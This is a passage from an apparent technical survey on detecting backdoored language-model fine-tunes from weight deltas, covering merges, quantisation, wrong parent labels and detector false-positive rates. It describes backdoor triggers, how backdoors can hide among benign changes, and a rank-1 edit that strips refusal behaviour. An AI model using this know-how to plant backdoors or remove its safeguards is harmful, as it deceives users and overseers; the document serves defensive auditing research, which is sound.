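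The output matrix of a language model, by contrast, gets a gradient in every row at every step, because it scores every token in the vocabulary and all the scores enter the training error. Some models use a single matrix for both input and output, so their embedding rows can change even for tokens that never occur in the training data. An auditor shouldn't expect Laya's pattern in these models' embeddings.

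Normalisation weights are short vectors that rescale the numbers passing through a layer, and their values are often near 1. LoRA normally leaves them frozen, but they can also stay the same under full fine-tuning. A BF16 weight of 1 has to move by at least 0.002 before its stored value changes, and 1,000 random-sign steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ move it by only 0.0006. So an auditor can't conclude from unchanged normalisation weights that the developer froze them.

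### Frozen layers and adapter targets

When a developer freezes a matrix, its delta is exactly zero while the other matrices change as usual, so the profile has a sharp step. Zhao and colleagues, for example, recommend training adapters only in the middle layers, leaving out roughly the bottom and top fifths. This raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 28% to 37.5%. The profile of such a model is zero for about the first fifth of the layers, then jumps, and drops back to zero near the output.

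Adapter settings can also produce different patterns within a single project. Billa's LoRA runs on OPT adapted only the four attention matrices in each layer, so every MLP delta was zero. The GPT-2 runs adapted both attention and MLP matrices. In a separate test, Billa put adapters in randomly chosen layers, which leaves some changed layers isolated among unchanged ones.

The table lists benign recipes whose layer profiles a detector could misread:

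| Benign recipe | Layer profile | Possible misreading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half frozen | zeros, then a jump halfway up | tampering limited to the upper layers | Billa |
| Adapters in the middle layers only | a changed band between two blocks of zeros | a targeted edit of the middle layers | Zhao and colleagues |
| Adapters on attention only | zeros in every MLP matrix | tampering with attention | Billa |
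| Adapters in random layers | isolated changed layers | a backdoor hidden in a few layers | Billa |
| Lower learning rates in early layers | a smooth rise towards the output | a backdoor near the output | Billa |
| Higher learning rates in weakly changed layers | unusually large early changes | a backdoor in the early layers | Li and colleagues |

Delta size can also jump sharply between layers when no layer's delta is exactly zero. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) fine-tuned a transformer that had learned to model orbits. The relative delta norm was below 2% in the first five blocks and above 10% in the later ones. An auditor can distinguish this from freezing by checking whether the early matrices are bit-identical to the base.

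Exact zeros can also distort a detector's threshold. Suppose a detector flags any layer whose d is more than three times the median over all layers. If a developer trains adapters in only 8 of 32 layers, the median is zero, so the detector flags all eight however small their changes. Leaving the untouched layers out of the median avoids this error. Judging whether the remaining profile is unusual would still require comparing it with benign models that have the same frozen layers and adapter targets. The zeros help to find such models, because matrices that an adapter didn't cover normally stay bit-identical to the base even after the developer merges the adapter into the weights.

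## Merged, edited and converted models on the hub

Some benign deltas come from merging several fine-tunes, editing weights by formula or converting a model to another format, rather than from a single training run. Each operation affects the delta differently. An auditor who compares such a model only with ordinary fine-tunes may find it abnormal for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

### Merges

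A merge combines models that share a base, without further training. The simplest kind averages their weights, and so also averages their deltas. Suppose that K deltas all have norm n and that the cosine between any two of them is c. The squared norm of their sum has K terms of n² and K(K − 1) cross terms of cn². Dividing by K² and taking the square root gives the norm of the average:

$$
\left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta W_i\right\rVert = n\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}
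$$

Khan and colleagues averaged four fine-tunes of Laya that differed only in their random seed, with n = 0.44% of the base norm and c = 0.42. The formula gives √(2.26/4) = 0.75, so the averaged model should have a relative delta norm of 0.33%. It was about as accurate as its four parents, but a detector that accepts only norms within 5% of the recipe's median would flag it as too small.

Other methods change the norm differently. Task arithmetic adds the deltas, often with a scaling factor. Model Stock averages them and multiplies the average by the fraction t = Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c), which moves the merged model closer to its base. The table gives the merged norm for four parents as a multiple of n.

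| Method | c = 0 | c = 0.42 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Model Stock | 0 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Sum at full strength | 2.00 | 3.01 | 3.98 |

Real merges span most of this range of cosines. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that identifies a model's ancestors from samples of its weights. The paper treats deltas from separate training runs as nearly orthogonal, but two of the three parents of the community merge Monarch-7B had deltas with a correlation of 0.987.

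Summing deltas is also a realistic way to merge models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to 12 community fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models. Of the six methods they tested, only adding the deltas at full strength reliably improved on the base model, usually by less than 1%. The sum of twelve unrelated deltas of equal norm has 3.5 times the norm of a single delta, while their average has 0.29 times that norm.

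TIES, another popular method, keeps only the largest entries of each delta and drops those whose sign disagrees with the consensus at that position. Hitit and colleagues kept the top 10%. At that setting, if the positions of the parents' largest changes are independent, a merge of two models leaves 81% of the weights exactly at their base values, and a merge of twelve leaves 28%. These unchanged weights, like the zeros that DARE leaves, can resemble the sparsity of reinforcement learning. Trimming also turns a rank-16 delta into a matrix that almost always has full rank.

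Merging can also distort the layer profile. The developer of NeuralPipe-7B-slerp blended two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that varied with depth, with the attention and MLP proportions changing in opposite directions. A layer taken entirely from one parent keeps that parent's full delta, while an equal mix of two orthogonal deltas with the same norm has only 0.71 of that norm. The merged model's profile therefore rises and falls across the network even if neither parent's does.

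Passthrough merges stack whole layers from different models without averaging their weights. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes such merges between Llama-2-7b and its chat version, and between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. If such a merge keeps the original number and order of layers, one block matches the base bit for bit and the other holds the full instruction-tuning delta, so the profile looks like that of a model trained with some layers frozen.

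An auditor can sometimes work out how much each parent model contributed to a merge. Because most merges are roughly linear, Bin Adil and Aamir fit the merged weights as a weighted sum of candidate parents, with proportions that had to sum to one. For Monarch-7B they estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, against published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The method depends on having the right candidates. When they left out the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B, the fit gave one grandparent a weight of 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than a direct contribution to the merge.

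Subtracting the fitted mixture instead of the base leaves whatever the developer changed after merging. The subtraction also removes from the difference any backdoor that came from a parent, so the auditor has to scan the parents separately.

Merges are a small minority of uploads. Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) maps about 63,000 Hugging Face models with more than 65,000 parent links. If every model had one parent, there would be slightly fewer links than models, so the surplus of roughly 2,000 suggests that merges make up about 3% of that sample or less. Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models.

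### Direct edits

Chat models refuse some requests, and in many of them a single direction in the activations (the numbers passed between layers) largely controls refusal. Some uploaders remove it without any training. They subtract the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones and scale the difference to a vector u of length 1. Then they project u out of the matrices that write into the activations:

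$$
W'=W-u\,(u^{\top}W),\qquad \Delta W=-u\,(u^{\top}W)
$$

The delta is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank 1. Take the 3 × 3 matrix W from the first section, and let u be (1, 0, 0). The edit sets the first row, (0.60, −0.20, 0.40), to zero, so the delta has a norm of 0.75, or 53% of the norm of W. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the matrix's squared norm on average, so the relative delta norm is about 1/64, or 1.6%. It is larger if the matrix's outputs have a large component along u.

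This edit has no trigger and acts on every prompt, so it is not a backdoor, but it matches the low-rank pattern expected of one almost perfectly. Its effective rank is 1 at every threshold, its spectral entropy is 0, and its largest singular value accounts for all the variance. Saving the model in BF16 adds rounding errors in every direction, but they make up only about 1% of the variance.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit changes the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix in each layer, and often the embedding table. The other 160 of the 224 layer matrices are unchanged. The 64 deltas in the edited layer matrices all share the same output direction, u, and the edited matrices no longer have any output along u. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce either pattern, so an auditor can use them to recognise the edit. If an uploader removes several directions, the delta has a correspondingly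 higher rank.

### Conversions

Many uploads are existing models converted to another format. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from 2020 to 2025 and found a fivefold rise in quantisation. Some conversions only add noise to the delta, but an auditor must reverse others before subtracting the base model's weights.

Converting weights between 16-bit formats adds little to the delta. Going from float16 to BF16 introduces rounding errors of about 0.15% of the base norm. The opposite conversion is nearly exact, because float16 has finer steps for weights of ordinary size. Bin Adil and Aamir found that their tool had mislabelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a BF16 fine-tune of a float16 base, as a quantised copy because its cosine with the base was 0.9998, above the cut-off of 0.999. If the two models have equal norms, that cosine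 implies a relative delta norm of about 2%, far more than rounding would cause, so a test on the delta's norm would have avoided the mistake.

Four-bit quantisation is much noisier. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a cosine of 0.998 with its 16-bit parent, which implies a difference of about 6%, more than the delta of many fine-tunes. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports an error of 0.1–0.3% for each cycle of restoring a 4-bit model to 16 bits, merging an adapter and quantising it again. A simple calculation supports the higher figure. Sixteen evenly spaced values covering four standard deviations are 0.27 standard deviations apart, and rounding to them causes a typical error of 0.27/√12, or about 8%.

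A direct comparison between a 4-bit base and a 16-bit merged model can still reveal a concentrated delta, although the same paper calls such comparisons uninformative. Suppose a rank-16 adapter has a relative delta norm of 1% and equal singular values. Under 6% noise, it would account for less than 3% of the variance. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each of its singular values would still be about 1.3 times the largest expected from the noise, so an auditor could barely detect them. A full fine-tune with the same relative norm, spread over hundreds of directions, would be hidden by the noise.

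The auditor can do better by applying the same quantisation to the public base, restoring it to 16 bits and subtracting the result. This cancels the quantisation errors if the developer merged an adapter into the restored weights. But after several cycles of merging and quantising, the auditor would also need the intermediate models.

| Conversion | Effect on subtraction | What the auditor can do |
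|---|---|---|
| float16 to BF16 | noise of about 0.15% | ignore it for larger deltas |
| 4 bits and back to 16 | noise of about 6% | quantise the base in the same way |
| Attention rows reordered | nonsense in the query and key matrices | restore the order |
| Several 4-bit weights packed into one integer | impossible at first | unpack them |
| Extra vocabulary rows | impossible for the new rows | match and subtract the shared rows |
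| Layers added or removed | impossible in the original order | match the layers first |
| Layer width changed | impossible entry by entry | look for another base |

Reordered rows are easy to overlook because every matrix keeps its shape. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the usual converter to GGUF, a common format for quantised models, rearranges the query and key rows of Llama-type models. An auditor who didn't undo this would subtract mostly unrelated rows and get relative delta norms near 141% in these two of the seven matrices per layer.

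Adding eight special tokens to Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary adds eight rows each to the embedding table and output matrix, but all 224 layer matrices keep their shapes. Wang and colleagues treat models with different matrix shapes as members of separate families, which would wrongly exclude this fine-tune from Llama-3.1-8B's family.

Extra layers are harder to handle. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, expanded from a 32-layer model, and modelDNA found no match because the layer counts differed. An auditor could compare each of the 48 layers with each of the original 32 (1,536 comparisons) and subtract the closest original layer from each. This works only if the new layers began as copies and later training did not move them too far from the originals.

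### Missing and wrong parents

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the parent, and most model pages do not name one. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,751,212 repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable base-model information for 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. Horwitz and colleagues had earlier found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. Some of the unlabeled models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so these figures somewhat overstate how many labels are missing.

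Counts of wrong labels are harder to find. Lan and colleagues report that users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes adapters whose matrix shapes did not fit their stated base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Few users would notice such errors, because people who publish or reuse models check the base through metadata and reputation, not technical inspection, according to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026).

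The effect of a wrong label depends on how closely the two bases are related. Suppose that Meta's instruction training changed Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5%, which is below the 13% ceiling that *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports for companies' post-trained models. Suppose also that a user then fine-tunes the resulting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and changes it by 0.3%. If the two changes are orthogonal, the auditor would measure:

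| Base subtracted | Relative delta norm |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the true parent | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the grandparent | 4.5% |
| An unrelated model of the same shape | about 141% |

The user's own changes make up only 0.4% of the squared norm of the delta from the grandparent model. A backdoor among them would be a tiny part of that delta, which looks like ordinary instruction training.

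Subtracting a sibling fine-tune instead of the true base is harder to notice. If two fine-tunes of the same base have deltas of equal norm n, with cosine c between them, the difference between the models has norm n√(2(1 − c)). For two seeds of Laya this gives 0.47%, close to the 0.44% from the true base. The norm looks normal, but the delta includes the sibling's changes with their signs reversed.

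The model with the closest weights is not always the parent. Lan and colleagues compressed five variants of Qwen2.5-3B by storing only their differences from another model. Using the pretrained base each time saved 29% of the space, while choosing the best match for each variant saved 47%. For four randomly chosen matrices in the instruction-tuned version, the best matches came from four different models.

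Telling families apart is easier. Bin Adil and Aamir correctly identified the parents of 13 models with well-documented origins, and none of 107 wrong pairings across families passed their threshold. They excluded wrong parents from the same family from that test, because those share ancestry with the model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) addresses the harder task of reconstructing whole family trees from weights alone, but its trees give each fine-tune a single parent, so they cannot represent merged models.

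### Checks before reading a delta

An auditor can catch most of these problems by working in this order:

1. Collect candidate parents from the configuration file and the model page. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats such names only as candidates, because software may fill in a path that exists only on the developer's computer.
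2. Compare layer counts, matrix shapes and vocabularies, and match up any layers or tokens that have moved.
3. Unpack quantised weights, restore the row order and convert both models to 32-bit numbers. Invalid or absurdly large values point to a damaged file.
4. Measure the distance to each candidate and its close relatives. Upload dates can help to rule out descendants, but Hugging Face gives every model uploaded before March 2022 the same creation date.
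5. If the page lists several parents, or different layers match different models, test for a merge.
6. Compare the delta's norm with the noise expected from the file format. If a 4-bit model differs from its base by 6%, the norm alone cannot show whether anyone fine-tuned it.
7. Check whether the strongest output direction is the same in many matrices, which would suggest a direct edit.

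## False positives that weight-based detectors report on benign models

To build most published detectors, researchers train many benign and many backdoored models, compute features of their weight deltas, and fit a classifier that scores models on those features. An auditor flags every model that scores above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign models flagged, so it depends on which benign models are tested as well as on the detector. Several reported rates are zero, but only for benign models that closely match the ones used to fit the classifier.

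### No false alarms on closely matched adapters

A perfect result comes from Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. Their detector uses a LoRA adapter's deltas for the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21. It computes five numbers for each delta:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all
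- the spectral entropy
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

This gives 20 features per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

For each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), the team trained 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters for calibration. They fitted the classifier on 80% of these and set the threshold on the rest. If the two groups' scores did not overlap, they placed the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest backdoored one. They then tested 50 new benign and 50 new backdoored adapters per base model. The detector flagged all 150 backdoored adapters and none of the 150 benign ones, though 150 benign adapters are too few to rule out a false-positive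 rate of 1%. An earlier version of the work, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives.

No single type of feature was reliable across all three base models. Averaged over the four matrices, the norm had an AUC of only 0.57–0.61, entropy 0.75–0.82 and kurtosis 0.79–0.98. A high value of the same feature could also indicate a backdoor in one base model and a benign adapter in another, so each base model needs its own calibration set.

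The benign adapters were very uniform. They came from one training pipeline, had rank 16, and changed the same four matrices in the same layer. The calibration set had 50 adapters for each of eight public datasets. The benign test adapters used four of these datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and SQuAD-v2 (reading comprehension). The abstract also lists code and classification among the test tasks, but the breakdown of the test set does not include them. So the test shows that the detector works on adapters trained with new random seeds, but it does not show whether the detector works on new tasks.

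Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose this layer and rank partly because benign and backdoored adapters were easy to separate there. On their combined measure of separability, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 only 0.07. Uploaders on a hub choose layers and rank to suit their own purposes. If an uploader adapts only the query and value matrices, as in the original LoRA experiments, half of the 20 features are for matrices that have no delta.

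A different rank can also move a benign adapter far outside the calibrated range. The detector standardises each feature by subtracting the calibration mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the rank-16 adapters have a mean entropy of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A rank-4 adapter's entropy can be at most 1.39, which is nine standard deviations below that mean. A classifier that treats low entropy as evidence of a backdoor could therefore flag a benign rank-4 adapter on this feature alone.

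The classifier could also be relying partly on differences in training data. The breakdown lists benign adapters by dataset but backdoored ones only by type of attack, so it does not show whether both groups were trained on the same mixture of ordinary examples.

### What PEFTGuard's accuracy implies

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) gives the classifier whole deltas instead of summary statistics. For Llama-2-7B, it stacks the query and value deltas from all 32 layers into 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A small convolutional network then compresses this stack and classifies the adapter.

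The team also built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters, of which 5,900 are benign and 7,400 are backdoored. Most settings have 250 benign adapters, all with the same base model, dataset, adapter method and rank. The team trained each of these on its own random subset of the dataset. The collection is therefore much more varied than the benign adapters in any one test.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy and AUC, but no separate false-positive rate. Accuracy still sets a ceiling on it. Their test sets contain equal numbers of benign and backdoored adapters, usually 50 of each. In the worst case for benign models, every error is a false alarm, so

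$$
\text{false-positive rate}\le 2\,(1-\text{accuracy})
$$

When the training and test adapters had the same settings, average accuracy was between 98% and 100%. The detector therefore flagged at most 4% of the benign adapters, and possibly none.

Other tests measured how well the classifier detected attacks that were absent from its training data. These tests used AG News, a dataset for sorting news stories by topic, and four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style. A classifier trained on the rare-word attack was 100% accurate on new examples of that attack and exactly 50% accurate on each of the other three.

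The drop in accuracy probably gives no information about false positives, because all four attacks share the same 250 benign adapters. If the test split was also the same, the classifier made no errors on the benign adapters in any of these tests, and an accuracy of 50% means that it missed every backdoor of the other three kinds. Finding new false positives would require a test with different benign models.

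### When the benign adapters change too

The benign adapters do change in tests of new ranks and adapter methods. Sun and colleagues ran such tests on PADBench after training PEFTGuard on one setting, such as LoRA at rank 256. *Z-PEFT* also ran them on PADBench, but trained its classifier on every rank or method except the one being tested.

Z-PEFT divides each delta matrix into blocks, one for each attention head, and describes each block by its eight largest singular values and eight summary measures, including entropy and stable rank. Doing this for the query delta, the value delta and their sum gives 49,152 features for Llama-2-7B. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter from these features.

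Before classification, Z-PEFT standardises every feature with the mean and standard deviation of its training adapters. This puts the features on a common scale but does not correct for differences in how adapters were trained. A benign adapter trained with a higher learning rate will still tend to have larger singular values than the training average, even after standardisation.

Z-PEFT's accuracy figures can be converted into false-positive rates because the method flags the n highest-scoring adapters in a test set that contains n backdoored ones. Each benign adapter it flags therefore leaves one backdoored adapter unflagged, so false positives and misses are equal in number. When half the test set is benign, the false-positive rate is 1 minus the accuracy. An auditor scanning a hub would not know n, so these rates measure how well the scores separate benign and backdoored adapters and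 do not predict how a fixed threshold would perform.

| New in the test | PEFTGuard: AUC | PEFTGuard: benign flagged | Z-PEFT: AUC | Z-PEFT: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, from 8 to 2048 | 0.995–1.000 | at most 8% | 0.960–1.000 | 0–8% |
| DoRA | 1.000 | at most 1.3% | 1.000 | 0% |
| LoRA+ (faster training for B than for A) | 1.000 | at most 2% | 1.000 | 0% |
| QLoRA (4-bit base model during training) | 1.000 | 0% | 0.992 | 2.8% |
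| AdaLoRA (rank reallocated during training) | 0.000 | 0% or 100% | 0.263 | 71% |
| Alpaca-based instructions | not tested | not tested | 0.635 | 36% |

Both detectors worked well on new ranks. Both did worst at rank 2048, where Z-PEFT still flagged only 4 of 50 benign adapters. Z-PEFT may have done well partly because each attention head's block in Llama-2-7B has only 128 rows, so it has at most 128 non-zero singular values, however high the adapter's rank.

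PEFTGuard's AUC of 0 on AdaLoRA means that every benign adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Together with an accuracy of 50%, this implies that the classifier flagged either all the adapters or none. Any threshold low enough to catch one backdoored adapter would also flag every benign one.

Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing ranks caused the AUC of 0 on AdaLoRA adapters. Low rank alone does not explain the failure, because detection did not fail on the LoRA+ adapters, which also had rank 8. The AdaLoRA backdoors worked only 11% of the time, but weakness alone should give an AUC near 0.5, and a classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters separated backdoored from benign ones perfectly. More likely, features typical of backdoors under one training method are typical of benign models under another. Paul's classifier also had an AUC of 0 on adapters made by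 steering.

The last row is closer to what happens on a hub, where uploaders constantly train models for new tasks. In this test, Z-PEFT was trained on adapters for news topics, film reviews, reading comprehension and a second set of instructions. It flagged 90 of the 250 benign adapters trained on the Alpaca-based set. *Z-PEFT* attributes the poor result to the attack, which was also new and used a single odd word as the trigger. Both the attack and the benign data were new, so the test can't show how much the benign data contributed.

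Training on more varied adapters did not eliminate false positives, and in one comparison it made them more common. When Z-PEFT was trained only on adapters of other ranks from the same dataset, it flagged 1 of 250 benign rank-256 adapters (0.4%), with an AUC of 0.9999. When its training set also included other tasks and attacks, the AUC at rank 256 fell to 0.887 and the false-positive rate rose to 17%. An auditor scanning a hub needs the broadly trained version, because there is no reliable way to know which narrowly trained detector suits an unfamiliar upload.

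*Z-PEFT* also tested a detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on the AG News adapters. By its description, this was the earlier version, with five features from one layer. The table gives the average AUC of each detector when the attack changed:

| Detector | Trained on one attack, tested on another | Trained on three attacks, tested on the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.872 | 0.943 |
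| PEFTGuard | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Earlier detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 0.479 | 0.468 |

PEFTGuard had only 24 hours to train in the second comparison, which may have lowered its result. The earlier detector failed for a different reason. The new attack can't be the main problem, because even when the detector trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC was 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for biblical style.

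A likelier cause is that the adapters came from another team, which used a different base model, rank and set of adapted matrices. The detector was 97% accurate on its own developers' adapters. At an AUC near 0.5, an auditor trying to catch 90% of the backdoored adapters would also have to flag about 90% of the benign ones. This result does not directly apply to the newer 20-feature version, which also needs key and output deltas that most PADBench adapters lack.

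### Small models, large models and reference models

The largest body of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and tested competing detectors on models that the detectors' developers could not inspect. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models and when reference sets are available. It was much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the hidden behaviour, did better as models grew but needed far more computing power.

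Reese and colleagues describe a classifier that detects trojaned models from simple weight statistics such as means, norms and singular values. Its AUC was 0.99 on two sets of malware detectors and one set of game-playing agents, and 0.95 on question-answering language models. On object detectors it was 0.75, which means a random benign model scored higher than a random trojaned one a quarter of the time. It was 0.72 on a third set of malware detectors, so trojans were not always easy to detect in small models. The team adds that the classifier was sometimes confidently wrong. Raising the threshold slightly would not remove such false alarms.

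In one experiment that held the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection accuracy fell as model size increased. Larger networks have more spare weights, so a backdoor can be spread across many small changes, none of which stands out. They also give the detector more features, and a classifier with more features needs more example models to avoid learning accidental differences.

Few such examples were available for large language models. The programme's April 2024 round provided 12 models for training and 12 for testing, and its October 2024 round provided 11 for training. If half of the 12 test models were benign, one false alarm would give a false-positive rate of 17%. A test this small provides little evidence of how a detector would perform on a hub.

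A reference model can help. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained a logistic regression on about 1,000 individual weights that best separated clean from trojaned models. Where the models shared a pre-trained parent, the team subtracted its weights first. The final TrojAI report gives the AUC with and without this step:

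| Models | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, first set | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Question answering | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Object detection, second set | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subtracting the base weights shifts all the models by the same amount, so by itself it can't make them easier for a linear classifier to separate. Huster and colleagues found it most useful combined with normalisation, which divides each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries. The standard deviation of a full fine-tuned matrix mostly reflects the base weights, but after subtraction it reflects the size of the delta, so dividing by it removes that size. A benign delta at 29% of the usual norm, as in Khilar's low-learning-rate run, would then look the same as a normal-sized delta with the same pattern.

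In one set of image models, Huster and colleagues found that the average Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that using them for detection was no better than guessing. A more flexible classifier that used the norm of each matrix separately was 64% accurate. If its error rate was the same for clean and trojaned models, it would have flagged 36% of the clean ones.

The programme's fine-tuned models were probably easier to analyse than many on a hub. Reese and colleagues note that fine-tuning changed the image models' weights only slightly, which made detection simpler in some ways, especially from weights. Companies' post-trained models can have relative delta norms above 10%, so subtracting the base model's weights leaves much more benign change.

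### Difficult benign models

Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI. Detectors often reacted to ordinary errors. A poorly trained image model that keeps mistaking one class for another can resemble a model with a trojan that causes the same mistake. Competitors had to design filters to remove these false alarms.

The evaluators also tried to make such models rare by aiming for high accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They left another 28,235 models out of the main datasets because those models missed the accuracy requirement or were surplus. This selection made the test of trojan detection clearer, but it also removed some of the benign models most likely to cause false alarms, which hubs don't filter out. The problem mainly concerns detectors that test a model's behaviour, but poor training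 can affect weights too. Khilar's Qwen models, which had learned their task badly, had the widest range of benign delta norms.

Some benign models also contain what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. If nearly all cow pictures in the training data show grass, a model may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. Flagging such a model counts as a false positive because nobody planted a backdoor, but the warning could still be useful.

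The programme's image rounds included a control that would also be useful for benign models. When the evaluators trained a trojaned model, they also put the trigger on images from other classes and left those labels unchanged. The model then had to learn to give the wrong answer only when the trigger appeared on an image from the intended class.

The equivalent for a benign language model would be training on texts that contain a trigger phrase but have ordinary answers. A detector that flagged that model would be responding to the unusual phrase, not to a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:" as triggers, but trained their benign adapters on standard public datasets. We therefore can't tell from their test whether the detector would flag a benign adapter that had learned a rare code word, such as a command to answer in a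 certain format.

### How closely the test sets resemble a hub

All these benign models came from researchers who were building a test, not from strangers who had uploaded them for their own reasons. The collections differ in variety:

| Collection | Benign models | What varies | Main difference from a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 450 for each of three base models | eight datasets and the random seed | one rank, one layer and one pipeline |
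| PADBench | 5,900 | seven datasets, nine ranks, five adapter methods and several base models | near-identical recipes within each setting |
| TrojAI | about half of 19,264 | images, text, games and malware, with many architectures | selected for accuracy, with few large language models |

PADBench most closely resembles the adapters on a hub, and Z-PEFT's tests on it are the most informative about unfamiliar uploads. But most of PADBench's adapters change only the query and value matrices, and many have rank 256. *Z-PEFT* acknowledges that the collection can't capture the full variability of adapters in practice. Neither adapter collection lists the learning rate among the settings it varies, although a lower rate was enough to make Khilar's detector flag two benign models. The collections also don't list merged adapters or benign adapters trained with DPO.

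Researchers could estimate a detector's false-positive rate on real uploads even though nobody has certified those uploads as benign. Suppose they download 1,000 random adapters and the detector flags 200. If they assume that at most 1% of the adapters contain backdoors, then at most 10 flags are correct and at least 190 are false alarms, so the false-positive rate is about 19% to 20%. The estimate is less precise when the detector flags few models. If it flagged only 12, between 2 and 12 of those flags could be false alarms, and the researchers would have to investigate each flagged adapter.

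## What a new seed, model size or learning rate does to a calibrated detector

A detector that flags no benign model in its own test has a threshold fitted to one base model and one training recipe. Two 2026 studies changed those conditions. Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* moved a detector to a larger model, another model family and other adapter ranks, and Khilar tested one on benign models trained at a lower learning rate. In both studies, a harmless change in settings made the threshold wrong.

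### A perfect result with a narrow margin

Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to tell ordinary prompts from prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a model. There were 30 backdoored adapters and four benign ones that differed only in their random seed. The benign adapters were trained on 546 examples. The backdoored adapters were trained on 15 to 24 more, in which an injection carried a trigger phrase and the label "benign". Every run took 200 steps.

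For each of the 196 adapted matrices, Lelle computed d, the root-mean-square change per weight, and several spectral measures, then summarized them in 19 statistics per adapter. The best statistic was the standard deviation of d across the 196 matrices, which had an AUC of 1.00. In units of 10⁻⁴, used for this statistic from here on, the benign adapters scored 1.024–1.052 and the backdoored ones 1.062–1.119.

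The statistic worked because the backdoor raised d by 1.9–2.9% in the MLP matrices but by only 0.4–1.4% in the attention matrices. Two of the three kinds of MLP matrix already had the largest d, so the extra growth widened the spread. Measures of spectral concentration were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.52–0.64, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found concentration more informative than the norm.

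The perfect score is unlikely to be luck. If the labels meant nothing, a given statistic would have a 1 in 46,376 chance of ranking four particular adapters below the other 30. But the gap between the two groups is small, at 0.010. That is about a third of the benign range, although the paper describes it as roughly ten times the benign spread. The threshold, set at the highest benign score, is only 0.9% above the benign mean.

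Lelle never varied the learning rate. A delta's norm is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a benign adapter trained at a rate just 2% higher would probably cross the threshold. Norms vary far more than that among third-party adapters. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), which screens such adapters before combining them, accepted some with total delta norms from 1.07 to 16.62.

The statistic also rose in adapters with no working backdoor. Three adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples respectively, scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113. All three scores were above the threshold, yet the trigger worked at most 1.7% of the time. The experiment had no control group trained with a few odd but harmless examples, so the detector may respond to unusual training data in general, which is common in benign fine-tunes.

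### The same statistic on other models and ranks

Lelle then repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same recipe, and on the 1.5B model at two other ranks. The table shows the results of applying the original threshold of 1.052 to each of these runs.

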